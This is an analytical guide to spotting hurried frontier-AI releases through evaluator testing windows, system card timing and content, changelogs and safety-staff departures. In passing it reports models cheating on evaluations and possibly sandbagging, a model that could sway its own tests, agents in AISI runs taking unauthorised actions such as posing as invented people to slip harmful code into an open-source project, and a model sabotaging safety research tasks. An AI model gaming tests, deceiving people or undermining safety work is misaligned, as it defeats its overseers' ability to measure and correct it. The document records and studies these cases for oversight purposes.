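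Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access an evaluator can have to a model. Black-box access, the usual level, covers only the model's answers and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, so an evaluator can estimate directly how often the model would do something instead of collecting a large sample of answers. The evaluator may also be able to fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the evaluator's own data, which can bring out hidden abilities. White-box access gives full access to the model. An evaluator could learn more from five days of grey-box access than from ten days of black-box access.

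METR's access to OpenAI's models shows the same thing. With GPT-4.5, METR ran quick experiments and saw a subset of OpenAI's internal results. With GPT-5 it had three times as long, but METR's *Progress Report* (2025) attributes the improvement to two other changes. METR used an AI system to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. The ratios of 25% and 75% don't reflect either change.

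For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a second version that METR describes as "railfree", the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to METR's questions. METR still could not measure the model reliably. It usually estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither number robust. More testing time would have helped only if METR could have used it to build tests that were harder to cheat on.

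METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. It received one checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November.

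METR collected almost all the results in its report after the warning about the bug, which left three business days before the preliminary report and at most six before publication. If only those days count, its testing time falls from 50% of the yardstick to between 15% and 30%. METR used the earlier days to study why the first checkpoint failed at certain tasks. An observer who knew only METR's phrase "two weeks" would not have guessed how little of that time went into the final results.

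The length of a testing period doesn't show how much work was done, because developers and evaluators seldom report how many people took part. Four people working for five days put in as many person-days as one person working for 20. Evaluators can also grow, so a ten-day window in 2026 could contain much more work than one in 2024. METR, for example, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Extra staff can't shorten every task, however, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

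AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators decide how many a model may use on each attempt at a task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models with larger token budgets got further, so a test with a small budget can make a model look less dangerous than it is. The size of the effect varies. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the most METR had ever used, and found only modest gains beyond five million.

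The token budget also affects how long testing takes. METR checked 385 runs of that model for cheating. If every run had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 12 billion tokens. If a developer limited an evaluator to one billion tokens a day, the same runs would take up to 12 days, and a testing period that looked long enough would be too short. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but does accept free access and tokens from the companies, so the companies have some control over this limit.

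### Other explanations for a short window

A short testing period is evidence of corner-cutting only to the extent that an observer can rule out more innocent explanations. OpenAI's own explanation is automated testing. It ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout the training of GPT-4.5 and again on the version it launched. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. Such a test can cover a wide range of ordinary use in a short time.

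Automation explains short internal testing better than short external testing windows. In METR's check for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, software flagged 27 of the 385 runs, but METR's staff had to review the flagged runs by hand and confirmed cheating in only 14. Human review will remain the slow part of testing as long as difficult cases need human judgment.

Automation can also make tests less trustworthy. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to fix the tools for testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. It warned that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tests meant to measure it, though it did not think the risk was significant in this case. Developers rarely admit in a system card that they tested in a hurry, and outsiders can rarely time a company's own testing. In the same card, Anthropic also described the model's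 safety evaluation as the most comprehensive it had attempted, so a company can run more tests than before and still be short of time.

Reusing old tests also saves time. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI relied on attacks testers had developed against two earlier products, o3-mini and deep research, instead of having people look for new ones. It argued that the old attacks still worked often enough to be informative. GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 51% of the o3-mini attacks, compared with 26% for o3-mini. OpenAI pointed out that o3-mini was bound to do badly on attacks designed for it. By the same logic, those attacks are likely to miss weaknesses that only GPT-4.5 has.

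Reusing a test suite is a reasonable explanation for a short testing window as long as models still fail some of its problems. Once models solve nearly all of them, evaluators need more time because someone has to write harder tests. Opus 4.6, for example, solved nearly all of Cybench, a standard set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress.

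A shorter testing period seems defensible for models that add little capability beyond earlier ones, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model but not a frontier model, since it did worse than the older o1 on most tests for dangerous abilities. METR's rough measurements placed it between GPT-4o and o1. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and judged it a low-risk incremental improvement.

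The explanation works less well for Opus 4.6, which had the shortest testing window of those the table gives a number for. Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the next danger thresholds in its safety framework, and it gave its judgement on biological weapons with substantial uncertainty. A developer that is less sure than before about a model's dangers has more reason to want outside testing. Developers also have an interest in calling a new model a small step, so the observer should check such descriptions against independent measurements like METR's.

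Evaluators may already know a model from an earlier checkpoint. In September 2025, Anthropic described giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 may therefore have built on months of familiarity with Claude models. The tested version may also differ from the released one, but AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Observers can mostly set this concern aside when they find such a statement.

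### Who decides what gets published

Most testing periods are publicly known only because the developer allowed someone to describe them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was meant to catch confidential information, not to judge METR's conclusions. It says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review and could freely publish any that depended only on information that is now public. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

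This doesn't explain why the Sol report has no testing dates. METR worked under the same terms on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a day-by-day log. It may just have written a shorter report the second time. The terms still affect how far to trust the signal. If an evaluator needs the developer's approval to publish, an observer should take a published complaint about lack of time more seriously than silence, because the developer had to approve the complaint.

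One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and METR later did a similar exercise at OpenAI. Neither belongs in the table, because both tested the companies' safeguards rather than a model before its release.

### Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, though similar American organisations got access. Anthropic had not given a reason.

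Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability, its cyber safeguards, its alignment and how easily people could monitor its reasoning. The contents list of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has no section named after AISI, although METR did test the model. This is a shortfall in external testing compared with Anthropic's past practice.

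Competition is one possible cause, but others fit the facts at least as well. The US government had imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. UK officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. But Ticong points out that Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in much the same way and still let AISI test it. The British government also told ITPro that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release, so not all American companies were keeping the institute out.

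A security incident could also explain why AISI lost access to the next model, though not why it could not run tests unrelated to hacking. A few weeks before the launch, according to Ticong, AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of its 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, posing as invented people to win the maintainer's approval. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the provider's cyber safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment.

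Saving time is a weaker explanation for AISI's reported lack of access to Mythos 5.1. Another evaluator does take up staff time just before a launch, but Anthropic found time for METR and American organisations. The record should show AISI's access as "reportedly none", with a note about the export restrictions and the security incident. Counting it as zero days when averaging testing windows would make Anthropic's testing appear to shrink for reasons that may have nothing to do with speed.

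## Timing and content of system cards

Until a developer publishes a model's system card, people use the model without knowing how the developer tested it. The lag is the number of calendar days from first public access to the card's publication. Weekends count because people use models then too.

If a developer promised to publish a system card by launch, or the law required it to, publishing any later falls short of that obligation. A late card is weaker evidence of inadequate testing, since the developer may have tested adequately and only published late.

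### Where to start the count

In a staged launch, the lag between a model's release and its system card depends on which stage counts as the release. If a developer gives a model to 40 invited companies on 1 March, sells it to subscribers from 15 March, and opens it to everyone and publishes the card on 1 April, the lag is 31 days, 17 days or zero.

The best starting point is the first day the model was publicly available, free or paid. Invited partners' access belongs in a separate column because the developer can brief them privately. Labels such as "experimental" and "preview" shouldn't change the date if the public can already use the model. PauseAI (2025), a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, uses the same rule: "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed".

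### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that the announcement didn't mention safety. Google published no card with the release, so nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was experimental. According to TIME, she said Google had already run safety tests. Its practice was to release experimental models in a limited way, gather feedback and publish the card at the production launch. This release hardly seems limited, though, because a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and written on X that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap".

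The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card came out on 16 April. Kahn and Nolan counted six pages and TIME counted eight, and both found little in it about safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations, and concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas including hacking but was not yet dangerous. The model became generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google DeepMind's list of model cards now gives 27 June as the date of the card's latest version.

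| Document | Lag from public "experimental" release, 25 March | Lag from general availability, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| First card, 16 April | 22 days | 62 days early |
| Detailed results, 28 April | 34 days | 50 days early |
| Latest version of the card, 27 June | 94 days | 10 days |

Google's April card described the version of the model that the public had been using since March, so it can't count as early documentation of the June version, even though it came out two months before general availability. In a footnote to the 9 May update, Google identified the model it had called "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)", the March version. Google Cloud lists a newer preview from 5 June and the final version from 17 June.

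Google also stopped promising regular reports on dangerous abilities. In the April card, it told readers to expect them, "including one coming soon". By 9 May it had removed this sentence from the introduction and wrote instead that it might update model cards from time to time. The 17 pages may have been the report it had said was coming soon.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suspected that Google had not finished its tests, but said it might have a new policy of withholding results until it released the model to all users. Doshi's account fits such a policy, but the model had already reached all free users when she gave it. The 12 days between the short card and the detailed results fit unfinished tests slightly better, though writing 17 pages and clearing them for publication also takes time. Bankston blamed a race to market, but the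 public record shows only that Google was in a hurry, not that it would have waited if its rivals had been further behind.

The later documents did not say who had tested the model. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Its April update mentioned "third-party external testers" but named none. According to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, none of the technical reports up to June named the testers or disclosed whether governments had taken part. Google also published the promised technical report on the whole Gemini 2.5 family, and in the July version Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that the models "maintain robust safety metrics".

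Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind on 29 August of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments, in a letter that PauseAI organised. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, commit to a schedule for safety reports, and name its outside testers and give the dates of their work, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The letter now has 63 signatories.

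Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March, so AISI's testing window before release was zero business days. The windows for the other three testers should be recorded as "not disclosed".

The Seoul commitments required companies to explain whether governments helped assess their models. Google did not do so for about five months, which PauseAI calls an explicit violation. The 22-day lag in publishing the report is a less clear breach because the commitments set no deadline for publishing results, so PauseAI says only that the late report violated their spirit.

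### Other late and missing cards

OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, had a lag of about the same length between release and system card. It ran on an early version of the o3 model, which OpenAI released under its own name in April 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated 2 February, when subscribers paying $200 a month got access. OpenAI published the system card on 25 February, 23 days later (TIME gives 22). It began offering the tool to subscribers paying $20 a month on the same day, as Willison (2025) noted, so counting from that date gives a lag of zero. The 23-day figure is better because anybody willing to pay $200 could have used the tool from the start.

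OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch to the $200 subscribers. If so, OpenAI did real testing before launch but published the card late. The only evidence is OpenAI's own word, although it also gave Transformer some information about the tests on request. The commentary *We're in Deep Research* argues that the launch went against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments, a criticism that holds even if the tests were excellent.

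OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had assessed as below its danger thresholds. Without a card, people outside OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed those thresholds.

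TIME reported on 29 August 2025 that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. An observer should check the developer's own site before recording a card as missing, and note the date of the search, because a card can go online between a reporter's check and the article's publication.

| Release | First public access | Card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
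| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No card |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by 29 August, according to TIME | Needs checking |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None of its own | Depends on what counts as a model |
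| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |

OpenAI and Google both improved. Willison recorded that Gemini 3 Pro's card was online on launch day. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* promised a system card at launch and described some of the safety preparations. California now requires a report by the day of deployment, which may explain the 2026 dates. It can't explain the timing of Gemini 3 Pro's card, which came out six weeks before the law took effect. Google may have been responding to the criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro or to the new European rules.

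Google DeepMind's list shows only the latest date for each card, so using it would give a lag of 94 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of 22. A later update could also make a promptly published card for a 2026 model look late.

### GPT-5.4 Pro

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, it published a system card only for Thinking. Pro cost much more, took longer to answer, and had its own listing in the API. OpenAI also published Pro's scores on general benchmarks, including BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web. Pro scored 89.3%, compared with 85.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 84.0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

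Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued in *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of dangerous work, including biological research and cyberattacks. They could find no public safety tests of it. They had discovered the problem by accident with an earlier model, when they spent $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better, but they found it had no system card when they looked for one to compare results.

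A commenter replied that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that made several attempts at each question and chose the best, not a separate model. On this view, Pro is safe to release if the Thinking model is, since any user could ask the Thinking model the same question many times and pick the best answer. OpenAI had taken a similar position on o3-pro, an earlier Pro version.

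Mahajan and the co-author largely accepted the correction. They added a note that Pro models were "probably just fancy scaffolding" on top of the Thinking models, that the gap went back at least to o3-pro, and that other people had raised it before them. They also agreed that "system" was a better word than "model". They still recommended that outsiders test such releases quickly.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase a system's success rate. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30% of the time. If the software makes ten independent attempts and always selects a correct one when there is one, it succeeds 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of the time. Real software won't select perfectly and the attempts won't be fully independent, so the gain will be smaller, but a test that allows one attempt per problem could still miss most of what the system can do.

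OpenAI had recognised this itself in the GPT-5 system card, where it said it tested the Pro version's biological abilities separately because parallel attempts could raise scores and the Thinking model was already near OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. Google went further and gave Deep Think, a variant of Gemini 2.5, its own model card. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it tested GPT-5.4 Pro separately. Its card for GPT-5.5, published about a month after GPT-5.4's, describes how it evaluated that model's Pro version.

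GPT-5.4 Pro should have its own row in the record, with the note "covered by the Thinking card; no separate tests reported". Entering a lag of zero would hide the lack of separately reported tests, while "no card" would suggest that OpenAI had published nothing relevant. The better-supported charge is that OpenAI used Pro's scores to advertise the release but reported safety results only for the weaker Thinking system. The charge that OpenAI released Pro without testing it remains unproven.

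### Scoring what a card contains

Once most developers publish system cards on launch day, the lag between a model's release and its card no longer distinguishes them. A developer can also reduce its lag to zero by publishing less, because a short card with few tests is easier to finish on time. Meta published a card for Llama 4 in April 2025, but AI safety experts criticised it for being about as thin as Google's.

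An observer can compare system cards published on launch day by scoring their contents. For each dangerous ability, a card should name the tests, the checkpoint tested and the safeguards active during testing. It should also describe the method, including the prompts, the available tools and the number of attempts, in enough detail for a specialist to judge whether the tests had a fair chance of revealing the model's full ability.

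STREAM, a checklist published in 2025, turns this into 28 questions about tests for chemical and biological risks. They cover whether the test matches a real threat, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they got the model to perform, what the model scored, what the score should be compared with, and what the developer concluded. One asks how much time the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, which bears directly on hurried releases.

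Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied, partly satisfied or failed each item, but for lack of time only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The researchers had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their ratings.

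Some of the 28 questions are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for software graders, which leaves 23. Of these, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met in full. Combining the best features of every report would therefore at least partly cover about 70% of the list, but no single report covered that much. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 questions that applied on one benchmark and 8 of 22 on another. The best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23. The best for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19, even though that version of its report came out three months after the model's public release.

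None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last omission matters most when a developer is under pressure to release. If the developer hasn't said in advance which scores would change its conclusion, it can explain away almost any score afterwards.

One of the study's examples shows how a system card can mislead even when its numbers are accurate. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which made o3 seem no more dangerous than o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's choice may have been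 innocent, since SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. On the virology test, however, Gemini answered an easier version than the experts did, so that comparison favours the model.

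The checklist covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and Reed and colleagues looked at three reports, all now more than a year old. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. An observer can adapt the method to current cards by having two people score each card separately and comparing the card with the developer's previous one and with rivals' cards.

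### Results that outsiders cannot check

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS is the AI security centre at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation. The researchers assessed the documents, not the models.

They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, which depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. The same was true across the industry. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

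Independent tests of Fable 5 had a related problem because Anthropic's safeguards blocked some harmless test questions. Evaluators could either count those as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that about 8% of tasks went to the older model when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its benchmarks. A score for Fable 5 could therefore reflect one model or a mixture of two. These evaluators could not test Mythos 5 because its release was restricted.

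Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic played down declines in safety under a reassuring headline. AISI's tests, which Anthropic reported in the card, showed that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model was also worse at handling conversations about self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Simula found comparable declines reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

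The passage on self-harm partly supports this. Anthropic wrote that the models generally performed "similarly" to earlier ones, then mentioned some regressions and said that changes to the instructions it gives Claude on its website had largely dealt with them. A reader in a hurry would remember the first part, but the bad news came only a sentence or two later. By contrast, one of the numbered points in the opening overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins by stating that the model's "monitorability has decreased", meaning that bad behaviour has become harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. An observer can score emphasis by checking whether each result that got worse appears in the summary, and whether the developer introduces it as a decline.

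### Reading a change log

Developers correct their cards after launch, and some keep a list of the changes. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had logged six changes by the end of the month.

| Date | Days after launch | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 6 | Explained how the alignment tests relate to training, and expanded on their limits | Interpretation |
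| 9 September | 6 | Rewrote the section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded; removed a comparison plot and added examples | Interpretation and removal |
| 22 September | 19 | Corrected Astra's scores on the HealthBench evaluations | Result |
| 22 September | 19 | Added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | New models |
| 22 September | 19 | Added a note that some alignment tests had changed, with Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix | New results |
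| 29 September | 26 | Added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra | New product |

The corrected HealthBench scores are the easiest to interpret. OpenAI had set up the evaluations wrongly, so readers had incorrect figures for 19 days. The log entry doesn't give the size or direction of the change, but an observer can find both by comparing a launch-day copy with the current page. The mistake is unlikely to have affected the decision to release, because HealthBench tests how well a model answers health questions, not dangerous abilities. A similar error in a test of biological weapons capabilities would be far more serious.

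In the first change of 9 September, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and told readers to weigh that absence against the failures that remained and the model's awareness of being tested. The alignment results had been public for six days without this fuller warning. In the second change, OpenAI removed a chart, saying it did so to reduce confusion. Readers cannot judge that explanation, which may well be true, without a copy of the chart.

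The page is dated 3 September, but OpenAI added the safety information about Sol, Luna and dots in appendices on 22 and 29 September. Using the date at the top of the page would therefore give the wrong lag, so each product needs its own row with the date of its appendix.

A quick correction can be a sign of haste. Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and corrected it the next day. According to the changelog, Anthropic (2026) had attributed a quotation from Opus 4.6 to the new model, and had reported findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, that did not match the latest version of that group's report. Deadline pressure could explain both errors, but similar errors are likely in almost any long technical document, so they are weak evidence of haste without a base rate.

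Software can flag edits that a developer doesn't log, but someone still has to read them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company documents, detected a revision of OpenAI's GPT-5 card on 5 September 2026, more than a year after the model's launch, but OpenAI had only replaced some links. Counting revisions would give this edit the same weight as the HealthBench correction. It would also penalise OpenAI and Anthropic for listing their mistakes, while a developer that quietly replaced its card would appear to have made none.

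## Departures of safety staff

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just quit OpenAI after leading the safety reports for 12 of its launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

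Robinson knew more about how OpenAI prepares its system cards than any outsider could. Departing employees can describe pressures and arguments that never reach a published document, so their departures are worth tracking. But people leave jobs for many reasons, and most don't explain them publicly. Complaints about pace and culture are also hard to compare with a specific standard, such as 20 business days of testing.

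### Listing who left

The observer needs one list for each company, with a row for each person who left. The table below lists some of the best-known cases. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Superalignment was a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to study how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves.

| Person | Left | Job | How | Person's account | Company's account |
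|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI, AGI safety | Resigned | OpenAI was not ready for AGI | No comment |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Dismissed | He had sent the board a memo about weak security | Reportedly, he leaked information |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI, co-head of Superalignment | Resigned | Products came before safety | OpenAI had "a lot more to do" |
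| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Anthropic, pretraining | Resigned | Companies were racing and gambling with lives | The chief executive mostly agreed with him |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang | About 1 October 2026 | OpenAI, safety | Dismissed | The stated reasons were pretexts | They mishandled sensitive information |
| David Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI, safety reports | Resigned | The culture was broken and launches came too fast | OpenAI keeps improving its safety practices |

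The observer should classify people by the work they did, not by what they said on leaving. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he belongs with the non-safety researchers even though he resigned over safety. The list also needs a column for people who change jobs within the company. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a different research job. A count of departures would miss him because he stayed at the company.

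Developers rarely publish the size of their safety teams, but an observer can estimate it from the names on safety papers, the contributors listed in system cards and the job titles on professional networking sites. Each source has errors. For example, papers include interns and outside collaborators, and some employees have no public profile. The estimate should therefore be a range. If six people left a team of between 20 and 40, the departure rate is between 15% and 30%. For a fast-growing team, the average of the headcounts at the start and end of the year gives a more accurate rate than either one.

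The best comparison for the safety team's departure rate is the rate among the company's other researchers, who have the same managers, hear from the same recruiters and hold the same shares. Suppose a company loses six of its 30 safety staff (20%) and 60 of its 400 other researchers (15%) in a year. At the other researchers' rate, the safety team would have lost 4.5 people, so the company has a general problem keeping researchers and at most a small extra problem in safety. Turnover figures for the whole industry are cruder because they usually mix researchers with sales and support staff.

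### How many departures are too many

Safety teams are small, so their yearly rates jump around by chance. Suppose each member of a team of 30 has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, whatever the others do. On average three people leave. The probability that exactly *k* people leave is

C(30, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(30 − *k*)

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of 30. Adding up the results for zero to four departures gives about 82%. In the remaining 18% of years, five or more people leave although nothing is wrong. A headline about five departures from a safety team would then describe something that happens by chance more than once every six years.

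The result depends heavily on what counts as normal turnover:

| Normal yearly turnover | Chance that 5 or more of 30 leave | Chance that 8 or more of 30 leave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 15% | 48% | 7% |
| 20% | 74% | 24% |

Eight departures would be very unusual at a company with 10% turnover and unremarkable at one with 20%. An observer who doesn't know the normal rate should calculate how unusual the departures are under several plausible rates and report all the results.

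Watching several companies makes false alarms more likely. If five developers each had a team of 30 with 10% annual turnover, the chance that at least one would lose five or more people in a given year would be about 62%. Reporters also tend to count from the first departure in a cluster to the last, which picks out the worst few months. Counting by calendar year at every company, including those that haven't been in the news, can avoid this.

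More safety staff left OpenAI in 2024 than normal turnover would explain. In May, Fortune (2024) listed Leike, Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the other head of Superalignment, among the departures. By August, Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the staff who had worked on AGI safety were gone. If there had been 30 of them and normal turnover had been as high as 20% a year, half or more would leave by chance in about one year out of 4,300.

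This calculation relies on Kokotajlo, a critic who had already left, to decide who counted as AGI safety staff. It also assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, but colleagues often follow each other out, particularly when their managers resign. The calculation therefore rules out ordinary turnover but does not identify why people left. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who left, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and was not ready for the consequences.

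### Reasons given in public

The reason a departing employee gives for leaving is usually more useful than the number of departures. How useful it is depends on whether the person was in a position to know and whether the complaint is specific enough to check.

Leike wrote when he left that safety culture and processes had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he complained that his team got too little computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". In *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, added that there was no proven playbook for the path to AGI and that OpenAI would keep doing safety research on different timescales. Neither side disputed that safety work needed to grow, but they disagreed about how badly OpenAI was neglecting it.

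Evidence about testing emerged after Leike resigned in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recalls a 2024 report that OpenAI had rushed the launch of GPT-4o, which came out that month, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The Financial Times report about testers getting days instead of months followed in April 2025.

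Windows Central treats the Financial Times report as support for Leike, which is reasonable for his complaint about OpenAI's priorities. But Leike led research on controlling future systems and did not run the tests on each new product. Although his complaint was broadly right and came almost a year before the report, nobody could have used it to predict which models OpenAI would test too little.

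Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. In seven posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called for agreements between American companies to slow down, and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable.

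Coxon's account bears more directly on the cause than Leike's, because Coxon had worked at two rivals and described competition as the motive. But he named no test that either company had skipped or shortened, and as a pretraining researcher he would not normally have run such tests. He also objected to the whole project of racing to superintelligence, which a company could pursue while keeping every promise it had made about testing.

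Coxon's posts received 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Neither of the companies Coxon criticised immediately replied to the Associated Press, whose story MPR News published as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The number of views measures public worry in September 2026, after AI agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers. It adds no evidence of corner-cutting, and Leike had been much closer to the safety work.

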